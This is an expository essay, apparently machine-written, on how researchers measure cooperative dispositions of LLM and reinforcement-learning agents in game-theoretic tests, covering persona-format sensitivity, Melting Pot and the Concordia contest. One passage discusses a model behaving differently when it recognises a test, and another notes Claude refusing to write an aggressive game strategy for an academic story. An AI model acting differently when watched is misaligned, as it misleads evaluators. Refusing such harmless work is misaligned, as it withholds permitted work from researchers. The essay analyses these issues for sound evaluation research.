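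A single habit could produce such a reversal. Suppose a player always upgrades after a win and downgrades after a loss. If the player has just beaten rock with paper, they now play scissors. This beats win-stay/lose-upgrade, which has switched to paper, but loses to win-downgrade/lose-stay, which has kept rock. If the player has just lost to rock with scissors, they now play paper. This beats win-stay/lose-upgrade, which has kept rock, but loses to win-downgrade/lose-stay, which has switched to scissors. After any round that isn't a tie, the player therefore beats the first script and loses to the second.

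Habit may also explain people's success. The best reply to win-downgrade/lose-stay is to repeat a winning move and upgrade after a loss. According to earlier research that Zheng and colleagues cite, people already tend to repeat winning moves and switch after losing ones, so they could do well without understanding the script. A good score against a single script is therefore weak evidence that a person or model can work out how opponents behave.

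The individual scores are probably noisy. Every model's average is a multiple of one third, which suggests that each model played only about three matches against each script. DeepSeek-R1's loss by 20 is still hard to attribute to its motives. If it had wanted equal scores, the margin would have stayed near zero, and nothing suggests that it wanted to lose.

### From watching an opponent to acting on it

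To respond well to a script, an agent has to notice how the script plays and then choose a suitable move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for failures at both steps in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In some of the tests, the models repeatedly played games with two options and randomly generated payoffs against an opponent that chose each option with a fixed probability the models didn't know.

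Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from a model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They also asked the model for those probabilities. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's answers, so the models' internal activity carried information about the opponent that their answers did not accurately reflect.

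The models also failed to use much of that information. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama closed 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and the best reply to the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, this moved the model's choices closer to those it made when it actually faced such an opponent. This information about the opponent therefore influences the models' choices, but not reliably. Stating it in the prompt changed their choices more but didn't consistently raise their scores.

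These results suggest how two models with the same goals could observe the same script equally well and still respond differently, because they differ in skill. Motives could still account for some of the lost points. The prompt listed both players' payoffs, and a model that gave some weight to the opponent's points would sometimes pass up its own best reply. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models favored particular action letters, a bias unrelated to either player's payoffs.

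The models had to answer with a single letter, and they might have done better if they had written out their reasoning first. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* analyzes, sentence by sentence, a game in which a model plays against a script that always cooperates. Once the model concludes in its reasoning that its opponent always cooperates, its probability of defecting jumps. In Akata and colleagues' coordination game, GPT-4 did better after predicting the other player's move. Both results suggest that stating a belief can make a model more likely to act on it.

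Reasoning can also mislead a model. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the usual cooperative opening no longer made sense. GPT-4o, which had never defected in the first round of the ordinary game, defected in the first round of 70% of these games when it answered directly but only 35% when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma without being told and partly replaced the prompt's payoffs with the standard ones. A cooperative opening in such a case reflects familiarity with a famous game more than a preference for cooperation.

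### Telling motives, skill and wording apart

The differences in rock-paper-scissors are mostly differences in skill. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is more mixed. Qwen's improvement after one added sentence points to skill or wording, while the contrast between Claude and Gemini in the last round is consistent with different motives. A persona in the prompt can also change how a model plays, so even a stable difference under one prompt may not be a property of the model itself.

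Strong extortion would be a good test, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with it loses points. Experimenters could include the script's probabilities and each plan's average score in the prompt. If a model had defected only because it hadn't understood the script, it should now cooperate. If it still defected, earning 1 point a round instead of 1.91, the case for a motive such as a dislike of unfairness would be much stronger.

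The prompt should then leave out Jung and colleagues' instruction that the model maximize its score. If a model prefers equal outcomes, that instruction conflicts with its preference, and the test partly measures obedience.

Experimenters could also tell the model that its opponent is a program whose points benefit nobody. This should weaken any concern for fairness but not fix a failure to understand the script. They could test the effects of wording by changing the labels and the story but keeping the payoffs. Jung and colleagues labelled the options C and D, which may remind a model of the textbook game. Affonso used neutral letters and randomized them. Sobotka and colleagues varied the labels and the order of the prompt, and their results held, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between what models detect and what they do.

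Experimenters should also test these changes together. Someone who had tested Wang and colleagues' two changes only separately might have concluded that neither learning nor fairness mattered.

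## Does a language-model agent have a stable disposition?

Kuhlman and Marshello could predict how people would play from their choices between divisions of points because the same people did both. Testers could similarly apply results from some AI agents to others by identifying each agent's type and expecting agents of the same type to respond alike. This works only if an agent's type stays the same between when it is tested and when it is used. People's types are fairly stable over short periods, as the repeated slider tests showed.

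A language model's behavior also depends on its prompt, which developers often rewrite. If a rewrite that barely changes the meaning can turn a cooperator into a defector, a test result describes the model together with that prompt and may not hold after the next edit.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such rewrites in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their prompt gave GPT-5.2 the persona of a strategic player who maximizes its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a small table. GPT-5.2 played 30 games in each condition against the three standard scripts and a fourth that moved at random. In separate games it played a copy of itself with the same prompt.

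The table version earned 2.00 points a round more than the prose version and 1.46 more than the bullet version when playing against always-cooperate. Because 2.00 is the largest possible gap against this script, the table version must have defected in every round and the prose version must have cooperated in every round. The bullet version cooperated in about 73% of rounds.

When two copies played each other, the bullet version cooperated 76 percentage points less than the prose version. A larger study by the same researchers, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reports a gap of 75.2 points and includes figures for the table version.

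| GPT-5.2's persona | Cooperation with always-cooperate | Cooperation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% |
| Bullets | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

The ranking of the three formats changed when each version played a copy of itself instead of a script. Prose was still the safest, but the other two swapped places. The table version was the least cooperative against all four scripts, yet it cooperated with its copy almost all the time.

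Retaliation probably explains part of the bullet version's collapse. The always-cooperate script keeps cooperating after an occasional defection, but a copy may defect in return, and then neither side has much reason to cooperate again. The results also varied widely from game to game. The 95% confidence interval for the 75.2-point gap runs from 62.0 to 88.3, which with 30 pairs of games implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. The prose version hardly varied, so most of that spread must come from the bullet version. Cooperation probably lasted in some of its games but broke down early in most.

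The table version is harder to explain. Before the first round, an agent has no history, so with an identical prompt it should open the same way against a script and against a copy. It defected in the first round of every game against always-cooperate. Between copies, only 3% of its moves were defections, so even if all of them came in the first round, it opened by cooperating at least 70% of the time. Unless the model's behavior changed between the two studies, something in the prompt probably changed along with the opponent. One possible change is the label for the other player, which in the experiments on how to present the game's history was "Opponent" for a script and "Other agent" for a copy.

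The three personas also differ slightly in wording. The prose version mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence about adjusting strategy, while the bullets and the table give it a separate line. The separate line might act as a stronger instruction to finish ahead. The result would then be partly due to wording as well as format, but few developers would expect such an edit to matter.

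### Other models and other rewrites

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The next table, from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the percentage-point gap in cooperation between two formats. The figures for scripts are averages over the four scripts, ignoring the direction of each gap.

| Model | Prose vs bullets, scripts | Prose vs bullets, copies | Prose vs table, scripts | Prose vs table, copies |
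|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Tests against scripts would have hidden most of the effect of format on Gemini. The differences against scripts were about 7 points, which a tester could reasonably have dismissed, but the difference between copies of Gemini was five times as large. DeepSeek looks the steadiest, though format still had some effect on it. Ye and colleagues report a gap of about 1 point, which matches the comparison of prose with bullets, but the table version cooperated 7.7 points less than the prose version.

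Ye and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the game. One version offered a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person. This moral wording raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 points over the standard wording, while Claude Haiku's cooperation hardly changed (0.8 points). Changing how the prompt presented the history of play had smaller effects, at most 6.2 points for GPT-5.2.

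The 19.3-point rise doesn't fit the result of the persona experiment, where copies with the same prose persona cooperated 98% of the time. For the rate to rise that much in these games, the copies can have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the standard wording. Either the two experiments described the game differently, or the same prompt produced cooperation rates at least 17 points apart. In both cases, a single cooperation rate for GPT-5.2 would be unreliable.

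Running more games with the same prompt does not solve this problem. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often GPT-5.2 cooperates with a copy of itself, averaged over all reasonable ways of formatting the persona, and treats the three formats as a random sample. The cooperation rates in the three formats average about 73%, with a standard deviation of 43 points, so the standard error is 43/√3, or about 25 points. Playing a million games in each format would not reduce this error, because it comes from having tried only three formats.

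Whether a model looks stable also depends on which behavior the tester measures. In the later study, 100 simulated social-media users discussed AI regulation, with their profiles written as either bullets or prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same kind of action (post, repost, reply or stay silent) in 99.7% of matched decisions, but addressed the same person in only 55.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later version of the model that was steadiest in the prisoner's dilemma, chose the same kind of action in 66.3% and the same person in 14.4%. Some of these differences would appear even with identical profiles, because the models' answers are partly random and early differences change what the users see later.

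### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which divides researchers' choices into two groups. Design choices change the simulated situation itself, and include the model, what an agent remembers and who can interact with whom. Representation choices change only how the prompt presents the situation, and include the format of a persona, the order of instructions and the players' names.

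An accompanying audit card sets out five steps:

1. State the claim and what has to stay the same for it to hold.
2. List the choices that might affect it, and decide which of them correspond to something real in the situation being modelled.
3. Fix the alternatives, the number of runs and the standard for success before looking at the results.
4. Report how much each alternative changed the outcome.
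5. Label the claim robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation, or inconclusive.

The second step is to interpret a change. Moral wording can plausibly influence people too, so Ye and colleagues treat its effect as a condition that the claim should mention. But a bulleted persona has no counterpart in human cooperation, so they conclude that the claim of stable cooperation depends on implementation.

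The prompt's format is part of the AI product a company deploys, so a company that will always use the table version can test that version and ignore the others. If someone later edits the prompt, the results may no longer apply.

Ye and colleagues answer three objections. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to its details. They reply that other fields have developed routines for checking this, such as reanalysing the same data under many reasonable assumptions, and that simulations with language models need their own. Another is that language models aren't people, so even a robust simulation can't provide evidence about human behavior. They accept that such evidence is weaker than evidence from people, but point out that researchers already use simulations to test policies. This objection matters less when the model itself is the subject of the test.

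The third objection is that these checks cost too much. Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory work needs fewer checks than policy advice, and that researchers can check the choices most likely to affect their claim and report the rest as unchecked. A full audit would indeed be large. Their own experiment had three personas, three descriptions of the game and four ways of presenting the history, which makes 36 combinations. Playing each one 30 times against four scripts and a copy would take 5,400 games per model. They instead changed one feature at a time, so they can't tell from their results whether, for example, moral wording would restore cooperation in the bullet version.

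### Giving a model a disposition

If a model's own disposition is unreliable, testers might assign it one. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python program, and the programs played 1,000-round matches against one another.

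A program keeps the same rule between the test and its use, which removes much of the instability that Ye and colleagues found. Testers can also read the program. Unlike GPT-4o's programs, Claude's often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which suggests that they give more weight to being ahead.

Willis and colleagues checked whether the programs matched their labels. GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated with cooperative programs in 26% of rounds, and its cooperative programs almost always cooperated with one another. But neutral programs were nearly indistinguishable from cooperative ones. Both usually opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. The models may have a bias toward cooperation, as Willis and colleagues suggest, or they may be unable to identify a neutral strategy for this game.

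The meaning of "aggressive" depended on how Willis and colleagues asked for the strategy. In the basic version, the model read the rules and wrote a strategy. In the revised version, it also criticised and rewrote its draft. In the story version, it first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game. The table shows the average points per round that each kind of program earned against cooperative programs written by the same model.

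| Request | GPT-4o, aggressive | GPT-4o, cooperative | Claude, aggressive | Claude, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.09 | 3.00 | 1.42 | 2.99 |
| Revised | 2.57 | 2.99 | 2.18 | 2.86 |
| Story | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.24 | 2.64 |

With the basic request, Claude's aggressive programs earned 1.57 points less than its cooperative ones. With the story, they earned 0.40 points less, so the assigned attitude affected scores about a quarter as much. Revision made GPT-4o's aggressive programs more cooperative, which raised their scores. A model may also refuse the role, as Claude often did when asked to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics deciding whether to share their findings. Refusals were no longer a problem after Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

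They also simulated competition among 12 players, each of whom drew a new program with its assigned attitude for every match. After each round of matches, a copy of one player replaced another, with higher-scoring players more likely to be copied, until only one attitude was left. Eight players started out aggressive, so the aggressive attitude would take over about 67% of the time if it gave no advantage or disadvantage. With the basic request, it took over in 66% of simulations for GPT-4o but only 36% for Claude, so the effect of the same label depended on the model interpreting it.

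### Twenty personas in split-or-steal

A detailed character doesn't necessarily influence an agent more than a one-word attitude does. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, including a forgiving psychology student and a profit-minded car salesman. Four small open models each took on all 20 characters at two randomness settings, which made 160 sessions of 15 rounds, played in European Portuguese. In each round, the agent and its partner talked and then chose to split (cooperate) or steal (defect), with the same payoffs as in the ten-round games above.

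Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, played "always split" in most sessions, even though many characters were selfish, cynical or vengeful. The two Gemma models varied more. Whether the character made much difference therefore depended on the model.

Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the characters into five groups by personality. The prosocial characters, who trust others and put them first, and the principled characters, who are defined by duty and discipline, cooperated most consistently. The analytical characters exploited their partners most, even more than the self-interested ones did. But the analytical group has only two characters, and one of them loves taking risks. The principled group includes a woman who always wants to be ahead, which would make her a competitor by the definition used for people, so the groups are a poor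 substitute for social value orientation.

The partner also makes the results hard to interpret. It was another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a fixed prompt that told it how to talk but not when to split or steal. Unlike a scripted opponent, it could respond in ways that nobody had specified. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that the partner may have contributed to the high rate of cooperation, and they recommend fixing its decision rule in future work. Some agents running on Ministral also announced their decision at the end of the conversation, before the partner had chosen.

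### Measuring orientation in a model

Researchers can also give a model the slider measure. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses nine options on each of the six lines. It records the probability the model gives to every option and combines these into a distribution of angles. A single answer per line would not show whether the model strongly favoured that option or gave another option nearly the same probability.

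Combining the lines requires assuming that the six choices are independent, an assumption the paper states explicitly. Suppose a model answers every line as a prosocial in half of its conversations and as an individualist in the other half. Assuming independence would give only a 1 in 32 chance that all six answers came from the same type. The resulting distribution would suggest an agent with mixed motives, when the model actually switches between two consistent types from one conversation to another.

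Another approach is to assign the orientation in the prompt. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), language models played Port of Mars, a game in which players must maintain a shared habitat while pursuing their own goals. The prompt explained social value orientation and gave each player an orientation, expressed as an angle. Players assigned selfish angles asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than prosocial players did. This shows that the models could act on an assigned orientation, but not that an orientation measured without such an instruction would predict how a model plays.

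The habitat survived in 81% of the models' games, significantly more often than in recent studies with human players. Assigning orientations to models can therefore produce the expected difference between players without matching people's overall level of cooperation.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) inferred models' orientation from the reasoning they wrote while sharing a common resource. GPT-5's reasoning was 90% prosocial when the group had a boss but 65% and 69% individualistic in two versions with a king, so its orientation appeared to change.

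A better explanation is that the model's expectations had changed. Its reasoning treated cooperation as futile when the king was unconstrained or deceptive, and a prosocial person might conclude the same. Decomposed games measure orientation separately from expectations, but inferring orientation from reasoning about a live game mixes the two. The method also has no category for competitors, so it could not have detected one. Written reasoning may still help explain why a model stopped cooperating, but the label a model receives in one situation shouldn't be treated as a lasting trait.

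### When a model recognises the game

A model's behavior may also change because it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises half of its test games as tests, and cooperates in 90% of rounds in those games and 50% in the others. The measured cooperation rate would be 70%, but real users, whose situations don't look like tests, would see 50%. As with the persona formats, running more games would not reveal the error.

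The prisoner's dilemma is especially easy to recognise because textbooks discuss it so often. Willis and colleagues wrote their stories without game-theory terms, but the models still seemed to recognise the structure and wrote standard game-theory strategies. GPT-4o similarly partly replaced a prompt's unusual payoffs with the familiar ones.

Recognising a famous game is different from realising that one is being tested. A model could apply the same textbook strategy in a real negotiation, in which case the result would carry over. Ye and colleagues, Willis and colleagues, and Leon and colleagues did not check whether their models thought they were in a test, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were responding to the game or to being tested. The story version comes closest to a check because it hides the game during the planning stage. In that version, Claude's cooperative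 programs earned 2.64 points against one another, down from 2.99, and its aggressive programs earned 2.24 against cooperative ones, up from 1.42. Hiding the game therefore changed how the models interpreted both the cooperative and the aggressive attitude, though the stories also added details that the plain game lacks.

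## Do scores earned with one set of partners hold with unfamiliar ones?

A company can deploy the same model, prompt and code it tested, but it usually can't choose whom its agent will meet. Even tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, did well in some tournaments and badly in others. Agents that learn can also pick up habits from practice with one set of partners that fail with anyone else. Testers can look for such habits by pairing the unchanged agent with partners it has never met.

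### Environments and background populations

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large test of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each test scenario combines an environment with a background population of other agents. The tested agents can practise in the environment without limit, but only with one another. They first meet the background population during the test, when they no longer learn. A drop in their score therefore can't come from an unfamiliar map or rules.

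Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars have to work well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore has two main kinds of scenario. In visitor mode, the background players outnumber the tested agents, which usually have to fit in with the others' customs. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join them.

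The 2021 version had 21 environments and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded it to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios.

Most of these environments are small video games, so the background players need more than a one-line rule such as tit-for-tat. Leibo and colleagues trained them as well, but with special rewards. For example, they could reward a player for cleaning instead of for earning the game's points. For more complex behavior, such as cleaning only while others are cleaning, they trained several simple skills and wrote a short program to switch between them. They then ran 10 to 30 trial games and rejected any player that didn't behave as intended. These players are still scripted opponents because their rules stay fixed during the test, although a neural network encodes part of each rule.

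### The same agents as visitors and residents

In Clean Up, one of the environments, seven players share an orchard and a river. Eating apples earns points, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing and requires leaving the orchard, so each player scores more if someone else does it.

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents, which were rewarded for their own points, and prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the group's average. The table shows the average points per tested agent for V-MPO, one of their three learning algorithms.

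| Situation in Clean Up | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with seven familiar players | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Visitor mode: three tested agents join four players who mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Resident mode: three players who never clean join four tested agents | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Seven copies of one tested agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The selfish agents apparently never learned to keep the river clean, so they had nothing to eat in training. As visitors, they did well because the background players cleaned for them. They can't sustain the orchard at all in the resident scenario, but someone who ran only the visitor scenario would conclude that the two kinds of agent were fairly similar.

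The prosocial agents scored 85% less as residents than in training. The three free riders are an obvious reason for the drop, but the test also changes which of the familiar agents take part. Each tested player is a random draw from the seven agents that trained together. Suppose two of those seven had learned to clean while the other five ate, and the orchard needs two cleaners to do well. Even without the free riders, four random draws would include fewer than two cleaners in about 68% of games.

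The last row of the table supports this explanation. With seven copies of one agent there are no strangers, yet the prosocial score falls by 93%, because the copies all specialise in the same job, either cleaning or eating, and the group needs both. The resident result therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the partners and the loss of the mix of familiar partners that the division of labour depended on.

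A good visitor score can also come almost entirely from the other players. In a cooking game where players must work together to fill orders, every kind of agent scored 0 in training. When a single agent joined three competent background players, a selfish V-MPO agent scored 125.0, but an agent that moved at random scored 198.6. *Melting Pot 2.0* also found that the random agent beat all the trained ones in its first cooking scenario because it stayed out of the way.

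### How training scores compared with test scores

Training scores often predicted test scores poorly, and sometimes higher training scores went with lower test scores. The clearest case is an eight-player prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and then challenge one another. The results below are again for V-MPO.

| Situation in the prisoner's dilemma | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
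|---|---|---|
| Training, with eight familiar players | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Resident mode: two cooperators join six tested agents | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Resident mode: two defectors join six tested agents | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Visitor mode: one tested agent joins seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |

The prosocial agents earned more than twice as much as the selfish ones in training, but less than a third as much among seven unfamiliar cooperators. The change of partners raised the selfish agents' score by 14.0 points and lowered the prosocial agents' score by 12.6. The ranking also reversed with the other two learning algorithms.

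The effect depends on the agent's disposition, as in the experiments with people, but here the researchers know each agent's disposition because they set it through the reward. A prediction for the prosocial agents based on the selfish agents' results would have been completely wrong.

Leibo and colleagues call the prosocial agents' decline overfitting, which means learning something that works only in the training conditions. The prosocial agents had trained only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. This explanation fits the scenario with two defectors, where the prosocial score fell by two thirds, but it can't explain the result among seven cooperators, where hardly any agents defect.

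One likely reason is that Melting Pot counts only the tested agent's own points, while the prosocial agents had learned to raise the average of the whole group. This difference can lower their scores because after each encounter the player who earned less leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps, and in a tie the player who was challenged leaves. An agent trained on the group's average has little incentive to stay in the game instead of its partner. Background players did earn more on average when they played with prosocial agents, so some of the points those agents missed probably went to their partners. If so, the low score partly reflects a different training goal rather than a failure to cope with unfamiliar partners.

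The 2021 figures also rest on a single training run per algorithm in each environment. *Melting Pot 2.0*, from 2022, used three runs and reversed the prisoner's dilemma result, with prosocial agents doing best on average across the scenarios. Of the three algorithms, V-MPO ranked first overall and A3C last in 2021, but a revised A3C ranked first in 2022. The main suspected cause is that the revision added a technique for keeping rewards on a similar scale, which V-MPO already had in 2021. But the scenarios and training settings also changed, so comparing the two versions can't establish whether the prisoner's dilemma result reversed because of the agents or their partners.

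Some results did hold. In both versions, only prosocial agents learned to play Clean Up much better than chance, and selfish agents did better overall. A developer could not tell from either finding which reward to use in a new game.

### Practising with more varied partners

If agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they trained with too few kinds, more variety in training should help. McKee and colleagues tested this idea in *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They measured a training group's diversity by how differently its members act in the same situation. Larger groups were more diverse, and so were groups whose members had motives besides the game's points. Training with more diverse partners improved performance in some cases but not others.

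Mixed results are not surprising, because a group of partners can be diverse and still lack the kind an agent needs to learn from. Suppose half the group always cooperates and half always defects. Their moves are as varied as a choice between two options allows, but none of them retaliates or forgives. An agent that trains with them can't learn that defecting now can lower its score later. A method for generating varied partners therefore has to vary the traits that matter, such as how partners respond to the agent's earlier moves.

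### High scores without cooperation

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 public contest that used Melting Pot to compare agents from many teams. Teams entered agents for four of the environments, including Clean Up and the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 held-out ones. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier result.

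These scores carried over to new background players, at least well enough to beat the earlier agents' scores. But agents with high scores often left the background players with few points. In one game about dividing territory, two tested agents eliminated the only background player and then peacefully shared the land.

The winning entry followed hand-written rules and did no learning. Its developers wrote separate rules for each environment, including a way to distinguish their own agents from background players, and improved the rules by watching games. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries were especially likely to help their own side at the background players' expense. The contest was meant to reward cooperation, but it ranked entries only by the tested agents' points.

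A high rank therefore did not mean that an agent was disposed to cooperate, even though its score held up with new partners. Checking the background players' points would have revealed this. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests use several measures of welfare, partly for this reason.

The top two teams did very well in a few environments and badly in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the overall winner was the weakest of eight selected teams. Averaging over four environments hid this, so a user who relied on the ranking to pick an agent for that game would have chosen badly.

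The final scenarios weren't entirely new either. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response, although they couldn't inspect the background players. The organisers had also designed the held-out scenarios to be similar to the public ones. They later concluded that the two sets may have been more alike than expected, which would have made it easier to do well by specialising.

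### The Concordia contest

A successor contest in late 2024 applied the same approach to language models. The organisers, Smith and colleagues, required every team to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and to write only the code around it. That code determines what the model remembers, what questions it considers before acting and how it chooses among actions. One team's code gave each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picked the action with the smallest expected loss. Another team's code chose among several "expert" personalities depending on what the other players had done.

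The agents played in five text environments:

- friends deciding which pub to go to
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the game master, which also used a language model, decided what happened. As in Melting Pot, an agent's code controlled either a majority of the players or a minority. During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive a score. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios.

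The 25 teams' agents did not do very well, averaging 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five were clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

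The figure of 0.426 may understate how well the agent did, because its partners may have put the best possible result in a scenario out of reach. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners. If they made it impossible to score above 0.6, for instance, an agent that scored 0.426 would have achieved over 70% of what it could. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues addressed this by training an agent directly on each test scenario to estimate what was achievable, though that agent sometimes did badly too.

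The average also depends heavily on which scenarios the organisers chose. Smith and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.005, but the average score approached 0.9 in one scenario and was below 0.5 in most. If the 14 scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for a new set of similar scenarios would be 0.2/√14, or about 0.05, ten times the reported figure. As with the persona formats, playing more games would not reduce it.

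Having every team use the same model, Gemma 2, made the comparison fair, because nobody could win by paying for a better one. But it also means we can't tell from the contest whether the best code for Gemma 2 would be the best for another model. Smith and colleagues found that agents often lost track of their goals, and they attribute this partly to the model's limits. Code that reminds a small model of its goals might be useless to a stronger model that doesn't lose track of them.

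### Did the agents overfit?

Several participants said their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the teams tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, the low final scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

Overfitting is plausible, but the contest can't measure how much there was, because the partners and the environments changed together. The final scenarios kept the same five basic situations but varied the time, the place and the number of players, and added new partners. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed to test the same agents with new partners in the old environments and with old partners in the new ones. In Melting Pot the environment stays the same, so drops in score are easier to attribute to the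 change in players.

The final scenarios may also have been harder. During development, all the background players were inclined to cooperate, but some in the final were not. Even an agent that had not overfit would probably score lower with partners who offer fewer chances to cooperate. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their earlier comparisons.

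Some of the fall would have occurred even with the same partners. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of its agent, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.08 too high, because the team has picked the luckiest result. When that agent plays again, its score will tend to drop by about that amount. Contestants made 878 submission attempts, so many teams had several scores to choose from.

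Running each final agent again on the development scenarios would remove this effect of luck. Comparing the new score with the final one would show how much the change of scenarios mattered, though it wouldn't separate the effect of the partners from that of the environments.

### When the partners were other contestants

In the main evaluation, agents played with partners designed by the organisers. The five highest-rated agents and the rational agent then played a separate tournament with one another, where their partners were agents written by other people who were also trying to win. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses.

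| Agent | First stage: rating (rank among 26) | Second stage: rating (rank among 6) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| rational_agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The winner of the first stage came last in the second. Among these six agents, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is −0.14, so the first ranking was no help in predicting the second. (The ratings themselves aren't comparable between stages, because each depends on the other agents in the pool.)

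The top five agents started almost level, which explains some of the reshuffling. On the usual Elo scale, the 26-point gap between first and fifth means that the first-placed agent would beat the fifth only about 54% of the time. It is more surprising that in2ai_megamind fell below the rational agent, because it had started 111 points ahead, enough to win about 65% of the time. But three other ranking methods put in2ai_megamind fourth in the second stage and the rational agent last, so the evidence that in2ai_megamind became worse than the baseline is weak.

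The ranking method mattered a great deal in the first stage. cgcal, the eventual winner, ranked 4th under Elo, 2nd under a method that counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head, 8th under one that gives priority to the most decisive head-to-head results, and 13th under an experimental method that treats each run separately. In the second stage, Elo and the three alternatives all ranked cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion_agent third.

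Given that agreement, the final top three probably didn't depend on how the organisers added up the results. But every method used results from the same six agents, so the agreement doesn't show that the same three would lead with different partners. All six also ran on Gemma 2, so even partners written by rival teams may have behaved similarly.

### Partners that the testers designed

Keeping test partners hidden prevents developers from fitting an agent to them directly. But the mix of partners in the test may still differ from the mix the agent meets later, which can make the score misleading.

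Testers can include only behavior they have thought of and know how to produce. Smith and colleagues based their background players on common human patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. Those are sensible choices, but a real partner might be altruistic with friends and stubborn with strangers, or might change its behavior after a setback.

Leibo and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to test for trust. In one of their orchard games, two players must each guard one entrance to a shared room and avoid picking too many apples. No existing learning method could reliably produce agents that trusted each other in this way, so they trained background players with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. These players guard one side and take apples only from it, which makes them good partners for an agent that can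 trust. But they have no general grasp of trust and might behave quite differently if the room changed shape, so an agent that learned to rely on them might be relying on behavior that depends on the invisible line.

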